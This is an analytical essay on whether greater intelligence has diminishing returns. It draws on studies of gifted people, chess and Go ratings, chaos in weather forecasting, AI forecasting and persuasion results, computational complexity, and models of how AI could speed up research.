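None of this requires machines to reason better than people. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post replying to an earlier argument by Chollet, argues that scientific discovery would go faster if someone could simulate a larger population of average humans at higher speed, even though no individual would be any cleverer.

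Noah Smith applies the same idea to the economy. The supply of human minds depends on how many children people have, and nobody knows how to raise birth rates by much, but a company that wants more machine minds can build another data centre. Smith compares this to finding a way to make more land in any city. Physical work would still need robots, and he doesn't expect output to grow without limit. But he thinks each person could eventually have many intelligent machines working for them, which would amount to another industrial revolution even if the machines never reasoned better than people do now.

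## Do people and game-playing programs show diminishing returns to ability?

If ability had steeply diminishing returns, the most able people would do little better than those just below them. Psychologists and economists have tested this using records of exams, careers and earnings. Chess programs provide a second test, since they have gone from losing to good amateurs to beating every human player.

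### Differences among the most able

Many people believe that intelligence stops mattering above some level. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* mentions researchers who put that level at an IQ of about 120, which roughly one person in eleven reaches. For creativity, *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* lists almost as many thresholds as studies, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on the method.

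The best-known evidence about very able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and has more than 6,000 participants. Its researchers gave the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to children of about 12 who had already done very well on school tests. The SAT is hard enough to distinguish between children who all get nearly full marks on tests meant for their age. According to Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, the top 1 per cent of people cover more than a third of the range of ability.

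Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, followed 320 participants who had scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning before they were 13, as about one child in 10,000 does. By the age of 23, 12 per cent had a doctorate, and 56 per cent had one or intended to get one, which is over 50 times the usual rate. After 25 years, 44 per cent had doctorates, 15 per cent held patents and 7.5 per cent had tenure at research universities (Makel, 2016). About 1 per cent of the general population hold a patent (Park, 2008).

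These comparisons can't rule out a threshold at an IQ of 120, because most of the general population scores below that. A better comparison looks only at people in the top 1 per cent of ability. Researchers divided such a group into quarters by their SAT scores at 13 and compared their later careers. Lubinski (2009) reports that doctorates, patents, very high pay and tenure at top universities all varied with ability even within this group. Park compared people with the same level of degree, so that a difference in patents wouldn't just reflect more years of study. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that other things matter too, but that more ability is better.

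Some of the advantage may still come from opportunity. The researchers invited high scorers to summer programmes, and 95 per cent of the 320 took some form of accelerated education, such as skipping a grade. High ability at 12 is not the only route to an exceptional career. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people from the top 0.01 per cent with 586 graduate students at leading American science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful. The departments had presumably chosen their students for commitment and interest in the subject as well as ability, and that commitment and interest may have made up for any difference in test scores.

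### Whole populations

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a threshold in four representative groups totalling 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They compared ability scores from childhood or youth with later education, work, health and social life. For each outcome, they tested whether a curve fitted the data better than a straight line. A curve that flattened towards the top would suggest diminishing returns.

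The straight line accounted for between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the differences between people, depending on the kind of outcome. Allowing a curve typically added only 0.1 percentage points. Brown and colleagues found no level above which higher scores stopped helping or became harmful. However, a representative sample of this size should contain only about five people from the top 1 in 10,000, so it provides little evidence about the extremes.

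Swedish data seem to show the opposite. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on cognitive tests taken as conscripts. Better-paid men generally had higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score stopped rising, at only one standard deviation above the mean (15 points on most IQ scales). The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

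This study measures how able high earners are, whereas Brown and colleagues measured how well able people do. The two can give different results. Suppose that salaries rise steadily with ability, but one person in a hundred, chosen at random, also gets a windfall larger than any salary. The richest 1 per cent will have average ability, yet each extra point of ability will raise a person's expected income by the same amount, with no diminishing returns. The University of Amsterdam (2023) also notes that the study covers only men, one country and cognitive skills, and suggests that luck and family background play a large part in top incomes.

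The plateau found in Sweden may not hold in Finland. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used similar records for several hundred thousand Finnish men. His results resemble the Swedish ones for the bottom 90 per cent of earners, but at the top the link between ability and earnings gets stronger. On average, men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored at about the 60th percentile on the ability test, those at the 90th scored at about the 68th, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored at the 80th. When Terviö grouped men by ability instead, earnings rose across the whole range, again slightly more steeply at the top.

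Terviö's paper is a very preliminary draft, and he calls the difference between the countries a mystery. One possible reason for it is that his data replace the wages of each year's top 1 per cent with a single typical value for that group. He points out that this could hide part of the relationship at the top. But the replacement could also strengthen the relationship, because a man with enormous wages in a single year no longer ranks above men who earn a great deal every year.

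### Why income and patents give different answers

A modest difference in ability can look very large when success is measured by a rare achievement. Suppose achievement follows a bell curve, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher than another's. If success means being at least one standard deviation above the lower group's average, members of the higher group are 1.9 times as likely to succeed. If the threshold is three standard deviations, the same gap makes them 4.6 times as likely. Patents and tenure at a top university are rare, so they separate able people from very able people much more clearly than a good salary does. Terviö reports that in Finland about 7 per cent of men with the highest visual reasoning scores became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

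Income also depends on the work that people choose. Among the 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000, Lubinski and colleagues found that 42 per cent of those who were much better at verbal reasoning studied humanities or arts, compared with 8 per cent of those who were much better at mathematics. According to *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, people's level of ability generally predicts how much they achieve, and their mix of abilities predicts the field they achieve it in. A brilliant historian may publish far more than her colleagues and still earn less than an ordinary surgeon. Patents and publications are imperfect measures too, since some are worth very little, but they are a better guide than pay to whether more able people solve more problems.

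### Why don't the cleverest people run the world?

Sceptics often point out that people with extremely high IQs do not hold most of the world's power or wealth. If returns increased with every point, they say, a few geniuses should have taken control by now.

The rarity of very high IQs weakens this argument. On a bell curve, there are about a hundred times as many people with IQs between 115 and 130 as there are above 145. Even if someone in the higher group were twenty times as likely to become a president or a billionaire, the lower group would still produce five times as many. Many very able people also have goals other than power or wealth. Power would not have helped Einstein develop general relativity, for example. Even if returns to intelligence did diminish, a more intelligent mind could still achieve more.

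A more basic reply is that these comparisons include only humans. People's brains are similar in size, speed and design, and a difference of 15 IQ points is tiny compared with what engineers might change. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2013) that clever people, even those who study intelligence, don't seem to make themselves any cleverer. One reader replied that people can't rewrite their brains as programmers rewrite software. Another observed that nobody has all the genetic variants that favour intelligence, and that a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the human range. Breeders have pushed other traits far beyond their original range. After a hundred generations of selection for oil content in maize, the highest and lowest strains differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Intelligence might not respond in the same way, but we can't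 infer what would happen at thirty standard deviations from a study that covers only a few.

An IQ of 1,000 has no definite meaning, because the scale ranks people against each other and, with eight billion people in the world, the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. Lubinski and colleagues estimated an average IQ of 186 for their 320 participants by extending the scale upwards from SAT scores. If IQs followed a bell curve exactly, only about one person in 26 million would score that high, yet these children were chosen as the top one in 10,000. The mismatch doesn't make them any less able, but it shows how unreliable IQ scores become at the extremes. Even at 180, the average effect of ten more points is hard to determine.

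### What a chess rating measures

Chess has a better scale, because ratings predict results. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the formula for her expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent. A lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent, or odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1.

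In early 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used these ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton's CITP. For more than 30 years the best programs had gained rating points at a nearly constant rate. Meanwhile, computing power had grown exponentially, and the programs' algorithms had improved at a similar pace. So exponentially growing inputs had produced only linear growth in what Felten considers the natural measure of skill. He sees the same pattern elsewhere, for example in human health, which has improved only gradually while computers have become about ten billion times more powerful.

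Felten then supposes that designing better machines is like playing chess. A machine's intelligence would then increase at a speed proportional to its logarithm, and after a time T it would have reached roughly

T × log T

which is barely faster than a straight line. Between T = 100 and T = 200, for example, it would grow about 2.3 times, where a straight line through zero would double. Felten does not claim to know that machine design is like this, but he finds it very plausible, and thinks that people who predict an explosion have to show why it isn't.

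Whether returns seem to diminish depends on the choice of scale, since steady gains in Elo points are exponential gains in the odds of winning, as in Ord's chess example. Statisticians can also measure strength directly with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a player three times as strong as her opponent has 3 to 1 odds of winning. Ord thinks it is unclear which scale is right, or even whether any is.

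Changing the scale doesn't remove all the diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computation adds 60 points. That multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.41, so doubling the odds takes four times as much computation. If computation doubles every 18 months, the odds double every three years. Progress over time is exponential, as Ord says, even though Felten is right that each new unit of computation achieves less than the one before. Felten's conclusion about self-improvement also depends on how much faster a somewhat better designer produces the next improvement, which we can't learn from chess.

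The same problem affects the studies of people. Some intelligence tests use almost the same formula as Elo, with a question in place of the opponent, so that a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount. Brown and colleagues found straight lines on the scale that the test-makers had chosen. On a different scale, the same people could show increasing or diminishing returns. But people with higher scores kept doing better, and that finding doesn't depend on the scale.

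### Perfect play

Chess has a ceiling. From any position, each side has a best result it can force, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that result against a perfect opponent. Computers have worked out the result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, but not for the starting position. Most experts expect perfect play from there to end in a draw.

If so, draws limit how high a rating can go. Imagine a perfect player against a very good one who never wins but manages to draw some of the games. The formula then gives the perfect player's greatest possible lead:

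| Games that the very good player draws | Perfect player's score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 95 per cent | 512 points |
| 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 191 points |
| 90 per cent | 55 per cent | 35 points |
| 99 per cent | 50.5 per cent | 3 points |

One of Caplan's readers noted in 2013 that cheap chess programs had passed a rating of 3,000, while the greatest human players had reached about 2,800, and expected a program rated 10,000 within a few years. The leading programs have since reached roughly 3,600 on the main computer rating lists. Even one draw in a billion games against them would be too many for a program rated 10,000.

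The strongest chess programs would now draw nearly every game against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from openings that give one side an advantage. This suggests that little room for improvement remains in ordinary chess, at least as measured by results against the best programs. It doesn't prove that they play perfectly, since two programs with the same blind spot will both fail to exploit it. A perfect player might also win more games than expected by steering towards positions that its opponents play badly, but it would need to understand their weaknesses, because perfect play in the strict sense guarantees only a draw.

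Against weak players the opposite happens. If a perfect player always beats a beginner, her lead over him is infinite by the formula, even though her score is only 100 per cent. Ord warns about measures that can go to infinity like this without anything remarkable happening.

Go is a useful comparison because it almost never ends in a draw. Under the usual rules, the player who moves second gets a bonus that includes half a point, so the scores can't be equal. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. It also won 89 of 100 games against an intermediate version that had beaten leading professionals in 60 straight online games. Although people had studied Go for many centuries, there was still a great deal of room above the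 best humans, and programs went from strong to superhuman play in a couple of years.

Nobody knows how much better Go programs could get, but they clearly can improve. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program by slowly surrounding a group of its stones, a plan that most human players would have noticed. The program's high rating against normal opponents had hidden this serious flaw, which other researchers found by training a second program to look for weaknesses.

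### When a small edge decides

The result of a contest depends on the difference in ability between the players, however good both are. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of 1,000 chess games between its program AlphaZero and Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored only 57 per cent of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 52 Elo points, but it won about 26 games for every one it lost, so it would very likely win any long match.

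Repetition has the same effect in games without draws. A player who wins 55 per cent of single games will win a match of 101 games about 84 per cent of the time, and a match of 1,001 games more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A trading firm that makes thousands of bets could become very rich even if its forecasts are only slightly better than its rivals'.

Small differences matter even more when companies compete for a patent. Suppose two companies are trying to invent the same battery, and one would take 1,000 days and the other 990. The faster company gets the patent, and perhaps the whole market. Everyone else gets the battery ten days earlier than they otherwise would have. The marginal returns to intelligence may therefore be huge for the winner even when they are tiny for the world as a whole, so we can't use evidence about one to estimate the other.

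But greater ability doesn't always help. Two people who play noughts and crosses perfectly will always draw, even if one of them is a genius. A perfect chess player who starts without her queen and both rooks will lose to any grandmaster. Greater ability matters most in contests that start fairly even, leave room for mistakes and give the winner most of the reward.

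## How far can any reasoner predict and plan?

A chess player can see the whole board and knows exactly what each move does. A farmer deciding when to harvest has neither advantage. Next week's rain may depend on atmospheric details too small for any instrument to detect. In some systems, such details affect the outcome so quickly that even a perfect reasoner could predict only a short time ahead.

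### Chaos and the weather

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. If the first measurements have an error of e, the forecast lasts for

T = 2 × log₂(E / e) days

If measurements are a thousand times more accurate, the error can double about ten more times before the forecast fails, which extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40. A better reasoner might learn more from each measurement or find better places for the instruments, but that only reduces the initial error, and the length of the forecast depends on the logarithm of that error.

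Heninger and Johnson's essay for AI Impacts, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), uses chaos to argue that some abilities have a low ceiling. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations of the atmosphere more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess based on a place's past climate. Some error will always remain, because every instrument has finite precision and quantum mechanics makes atomic motion uncertain. Chaos can amplify even that quantum uncertainty until it has visible effects.

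Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. That fairly describes how forecasts improve, but not how long they stay accurate. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, yet errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow much, and astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

Chaos also leaves some things predictable. Past records can be used to estimate how often it rains in London in June, even though nobody can say today whether it will rain there on a particular day next June. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting such statistics. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

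In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the limit on weather forecasts may be stricter than the calculation above implies. That calculation assumes that errors double at the same rate however small they are, but small motions in the atmosphere change faster than large ones. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm hours and a large weather system days. An error in the forecast for a small eddy soon spreads to eddies twice its size, and then to larger ones.

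Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather patterns 500 kilometres across to those 1,000 kilometres across. A standard theory of turbulence implies that each step between smaller sizes takes about 0.63 times as long as the step above it. The total time is then

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 13.5 days

Measurements that cover only the first two steps allow a forecast of about 8 days, and four steps allow about 11. Measuring every eddy down to the smallest would still not extend the forecast past 13.5 days. This would be a true ceiling, whereas in the first calculation better data always helped a little. Lorenz's result depends on the small eddies having enough energy. If they have too little, the steps don't get shorter, and better measurements can extend the forecast without limit.

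Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the usual limit of about two weeks on useful weather forecasts. They used GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. It then uses that prediction to make the next one, so a 30-day forecast takes 120 steps. For two forecasts a day throughout 2020, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecast match the weather that followed. On average, this reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts were still of some use after 30 days.

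A real forecaster can't do this, because she doesn't yet know the weather that will follow. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such good starting conditions in time to use them. The adjustments may also correct GraphCast's mistakes as well as the measurements. Even on a grid with points one degree apart, GraphCast uses more than five million numbers to describe each state of the atmosphere, so there are many ways to adjust the start until it happens to suit the model. Vonich and Hakim checked this by putting the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather. Its errors fell by only 21 per cent, and the benefit peaked at four days. This suggests that some of the adjustments were real corrections, but much of the improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws.

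GraphCast also can't represent small motions. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), which also adjusts starting conditions in GraphCast, limits its conclusions to large weather patterns for this reason. Its grid points are about 110 kilometres apart at the equator, and even the most detailed version of GraphCast is too coarse to show a single thundercloud. Lorenz's limit comes from errors that start in motions of that size or smaller, so a model without them may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The experiment gives some reason to hope for longer forecasts of large patterns, but it doesn't refute Lorenz.

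### Forecasting elections and other events

Nobody has a formula for how quickly errors grow in political forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the irreducible error. In a passage of their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* quoted by Noahpinion, they therefore predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

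A common measure of forecasts shows what being close to the irreducible error would mean. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose an event has probability p given all the available information, and the forecaster says f. Her expected score is

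p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on how well she reasons. If p is 80 per cent, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.16, and someone who says 70 per cent can expect 0.17. So perfect reasoning would improve the second forecaster's score by only about 6 per cent.

That small difference can still matter. If a bookmaker offered odds based on the 70 per cent forecast, the perfect forecaster could make an average profit of 14 per cent on her bets. Whether AI outperforms people "meaningfully" therefore depends on what the forecasts are for. Small differences are also hard to detect. In this example, it would take about 250 independent questions to clearly distinguish the perfect forecaster's lead from luck, and few countries have held that many national elections.

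Nobody can observe p for a single election either, so an error that looks irreducible may be one that people don't know how to reduce. Noah Smith suggests that society and nature may follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too complex for people to grasp or explain to each other but that a machine could use. His example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it without much success, yet AI models can write fluently. Elections may have similar patterns, but AI models learned language from trillions of words, whereas the world has held only a few thousand national elections.

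Comparisons with good human forecasters provide more direct evidence. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing test of AI systems. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model had 0.101 (lower is better). If the superforecasters had used the available information perfectly, that gap would mean that the model's probabilities were typically about 14 percentage points out. This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is a weak test because their prediction is about whether AI will eventually pull ahead, and because many ForecastBench questions have nothing to do with geopolitics.

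AI systems have since done better in the seasonal cups run by the forecasting website Metaculus, where they compete with people. One finished eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system won a later cup for the first time. These results make the prediction less plausible but don't refute it as worded, because the cups cover many subjects and most of the people who enter don't work in trained teams. Each season also has only a few dozen questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner was probably lucky as well as skilled. First place also doesn't show how much better the winner's forecasts were. A clear refutation would require an AI system to beat a trained team on several hundred geopolitical questions, by a margin large enough to change someone's decisions.

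### Persuasion

The claim about persuasion looks weaker. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If that holds up, even people who persuade for a living are well short of the best possible persuader.

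Neither result quite tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Someone who changes her mind after a debate has not necessarily done anything against her own interests. A donor gives up money, but she may care about the cause and be glad she gave. People might resist much more strongly if an AI system tried to talk them into something that would clearly harm them. So skilled humans seem to be far from the limit in persuasion generally, but they could still be close to it in persuading people to act against their own interests.

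Chaos may also limit persuasion. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether this makes the brain as a whole unpredictable. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to keep precise control of anyone for long. But a persuader can choose each argument after hearing the last reply, so she doesn't need to predict the whole conversation.

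### Problems too large to search

Some problems would be hard even for a reasoner who knew all the relevant facts. Searching every combination of n yes-or-no choices, for example, takes up to 2^n steps. At a billion steps a second, a computer can search 50 choices in 13 days. A computer a million times faster could search only about 70 in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

A better method can help more than a faster computer. In a problem called 3-SAT, the task is to find out whether any combination of answers to a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Computer scientists have found methods that need only about 1.31^n steps for n variables in the worst case. If each step takes the same time as before, such a method can handle about 128 variables in 13 days, while trying every combination can handle only 50. But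 the number of steps still grows exponentially, so a million times more computation adds only about 51 variables.

For decades many computer scientists believed that no method could avoid this kind of growth. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that there is some constant ε above zero for which no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(εn) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an algorithm that refutes it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms need

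2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for large enough problems it falls below εn, however small ε is. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review of the claims. So is Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and said that he felt vindicated.

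If the review confirms the result, it will show that some of the limits people cite in arguments about superintelligence are only conjectures. Nobody has even proved that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that the new algorithms don't settle that question.

The limit has barely changed, however. Brunner and colleagues point out that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible. It implies that no algorithm can reduce the exponent from n to a lower power, such as n^0.99. They show that many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

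The new algorithms may not help with some related problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems in which the chosen points of a network must all be connected to each other. The natural way to turn such a problem into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, so the exponent in the formula above grows faster than n and the advantage disappears.

The new algorithms are also useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, even with Majdoddin's improvements, Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best older methods only on problems with more than about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm built in the same general way could beat those methods below about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin wrote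 the paper with the help of Claude models and based these figures on a simplified formula for the running time, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the algorithm to be practical.

### Ways around hard problems

Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such results reveal little about how capable AI could become. One of his reasons is that an approximate answer is often good enough. For example, a delivery company gains almost as much from a route that is nearly the shortest as from the shortest one.

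Theorists also usually study the worst case, and typical cases can be far easier. Chip designers routinely use programs that solve problems like 3-SAT with a million variables, because those problems have structure that the programs can exploit. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, similarly argues that most results in complexity theory are about methods that must work on every version of a problem as it grows without limit, and that a reasoner can be useful without such a method.

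A planner can sometimes make the problem easier. If a factory's timetable is too hard to optimise, its managers can leave gaps between jobs or buy another machine so that a simple timetable will do. Small gains can also compound. If an engineer improves a design by 1 per cent a hundred times, and each improvement builds on the last, the design will be 2.7 times as good. In a contest such as a patent race, a slight advantage can win the whole prize.

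A reader of *Complexity no bar to AI* on the forum LessWrong objected that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for approximate answers to average cases. For example, sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, while simulating quantum mechanics seems to be hard in both. This is a good reason not to dismiss complexity theory altogether, but it also suggests checking the particular task before concluding that greater intelligence won't help.

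Most of Gwern's replies fail for encryption. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases seem to be hard, and a nearly correct key is as useless as a random one. Finding a 256-bit key by trying every possibility would take up to 2^256 steps, so a million times more computation would hardly help a thief. But she can change the problem, for instance by tricking someone into giving her the password.

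Genewein and colleagues write that just adding computation to an exhaustive search fails in nearly all realistic tasks. Progress comes from better judgement about where to search, which is part of what people usually mean by intelligence. So if exhaustive search has severe diminishing returns, good judgement may be more valuable as a result.

### Planning with feedback

Planning in the real world seems to combine all these difficulties. A plan with 30 decisions and ten options for each has 10^30 versions, and the outcome of every version may be uncertain. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no physically possible computer could evaluate all the possible outcomes of acting in an open environment. But a reasoner can plan well without evaluating them all. Heylighen cites Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems, who described achieving a goal as keeping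 many connected variables within desirable limits. A reasoner can do that by watching for variables that drift too far and pushing them back.

Navigators steer spacecraft this way. If a spacecraft sets off on a 200-day journey to Mars with its sideways speed wrong by one metre per second, then, ignoring gravity, it will miss by about 17,000 kilometres, or two and a half times the width of the planet. Engineers can't avoid this by prediction alone, because they can't know in advance exactly how the rocket will perform.

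Instead, the navigators track the spacecraft for ten days, measure the error and fire its engine to correct it. If this correction is accurate to one centimetre per second, the spacecraft will miss its target by about 160 kilometres. Ten days before arrival, they correct the course again with the same accuracy, which reduces the miss to about 9 kilometres. They have reduced the error by a factor of nearly two thousand without predicting how the rocket would perform.

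The plan still requires some foresight. The first correction changes the speed by about 1.05 metres per second. If the navigators waited until ten days before arrival to make their only correction, they would need a change of 20 metres per second, because the spacecraft would by then be far off course. They must also decide before launch to carry spare fuel, so that they can correct errors they can't foresee.

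Feedback can make chaos manageable. If errors double every two days but a controller can correct them every day, they grow only by a factor of about 1.4 between corrections. The controller needs to predict only one day ahead, however long the system must stay on course. Chaos can also be useful, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA sent a satellite called ISEE-3 to a comet with very little fuel by making small changes to its path before it swung past the Moon. Weather forecasters can't steer a storm this way because they can't push the air precisely enough or measure it well enough to know which push would help.

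Corrections are also useless if they come too late. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Mars and the Earth, and a landing takes around seven, so by the time people hear that something has gone wrong, the spacecraft may already have crashed. Engineers solve this by putting the feedback on board, so that the spacecraft measures its own height and speed and adjusts its descent. But they still have to predict what could go wrong well enough to build a system that can deal with it.

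In other cases, feedback is slow wherever the controls are. A government that reforms its pension system may not learn for thirty years whether the reform worked. Genewein and colleagues list economies and societies among the systems that may be impossible to simulate accurately enough to replace real results. Opponents can also watch the corrections and adapt to them. Keeping options open takes up capacity too, since every kilogram of spare fuel takes the place of a kilogram of scientific instruments.

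Long-range predictions matter most for decisions that nobody can undo. If engineers bury nuclear waste in the wrong rock, the mistake may be discovered only after the waste has reached the groundwater. Rock changes slowly and fairly predictably, so better reasoning could help a great deal in choosing the site. Releasing a new species into the wild is also hard to undo, but its effects may be much less predictable. A very intelligent planner might do no better than a cautious person who first tested the release on a small island.

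## How much would greater ability speed up research?

A test release of animals on an island takes years because they have to breed before anyone can see the effects. A more intelligent planner would have to wait just as long. Most research combines thinking with this kind of waiting, so the benefit of greater ability depends on how much of the time is spent thinking and whether better thinking can also shorten the wait.

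Suppose a project takes ten months, with five months of thinking and five of waiting for experiments to finish. If the thinking became instantaneous, the project would run twice as fast. If thinking took nine of the ten months, it would run ten times as fast. In general, if thinking takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When p is a half, thinking ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and thinking a million times faster speeds it up by just under 2. But the formula assumes that a better researcher would run the same experiments in the same order, and much of the disagreement is about whether that assumption is true.

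### Amodei's five factors

In his essay, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still limit what they could do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
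- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and institutions slow things down. Supersonic flight worked technically, for example, but regulation and public fears limited its use.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these factors to hold intelligence back most at first. Later, greater intelligence could make it possible to work around some of them, for example by inventing a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

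For biology, he guesses that such systems could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, that let biologists measure or change living things precisely. He thinks that more talented researchers could find such tools at least ten times as fast. The same people often make several of these discoveries, and many began as small projects that others thought unpromising. Some also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

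These are good reasons to think that ingenuity matters, though they don't establish the factor of ten. People who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and more funding. And part of the delay with CRISPR was due to a lack of data, since biologists recognised its purpose only after they had sequenced enough viruses to notice that it contained pieces of viral DNA.

By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could make biology ten times as fast only if thinking now took at least 90 per cent of the time. It clearly takes less than that for new medicines, because clinical trials last for years. Amodei's estimate therefore depends on AI systems also choosing better experiments, inventing better tools and running many projects at once. He is very sceptical that they could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must follow others and new equipment takes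 time to build. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He sees the firm limit as the minimum time needed to finish a chain of experiments, and a great many chains could run at once.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model to answer the question Amodei suggested, about the marginal returns to intelligence. He divides research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an instrument and analysing the results. In his model, a laboratory splits a fixed budget between people and machines. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

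In the model, progress is proportional to a kind of average of the output r of every task:

progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. When θ is 1, total output is the ordinary average of the task outputs, so a huge output at one task can make up for poor output at the others. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and a machine raises one of them to a million. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to about 2.

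Suppose machines become m times as productive at the tasks they already do, and the laboratory spends a share S of its budget on them. When θ is −1, Jones's formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / [1 − S(1 − 1/√m)]²

About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour, so Jones often takes S to be a third. Machines that are 100 times as productive then make progress 2.04 times as fast, and infinitely productive machines make it only 2.25 times as fast. The 2.25 is 1.5 multiplied by 1.5. The first 1.5 arises because the machines' tasks no longer slow the research, and the second because the laboratory can hire more people with the money it saves.

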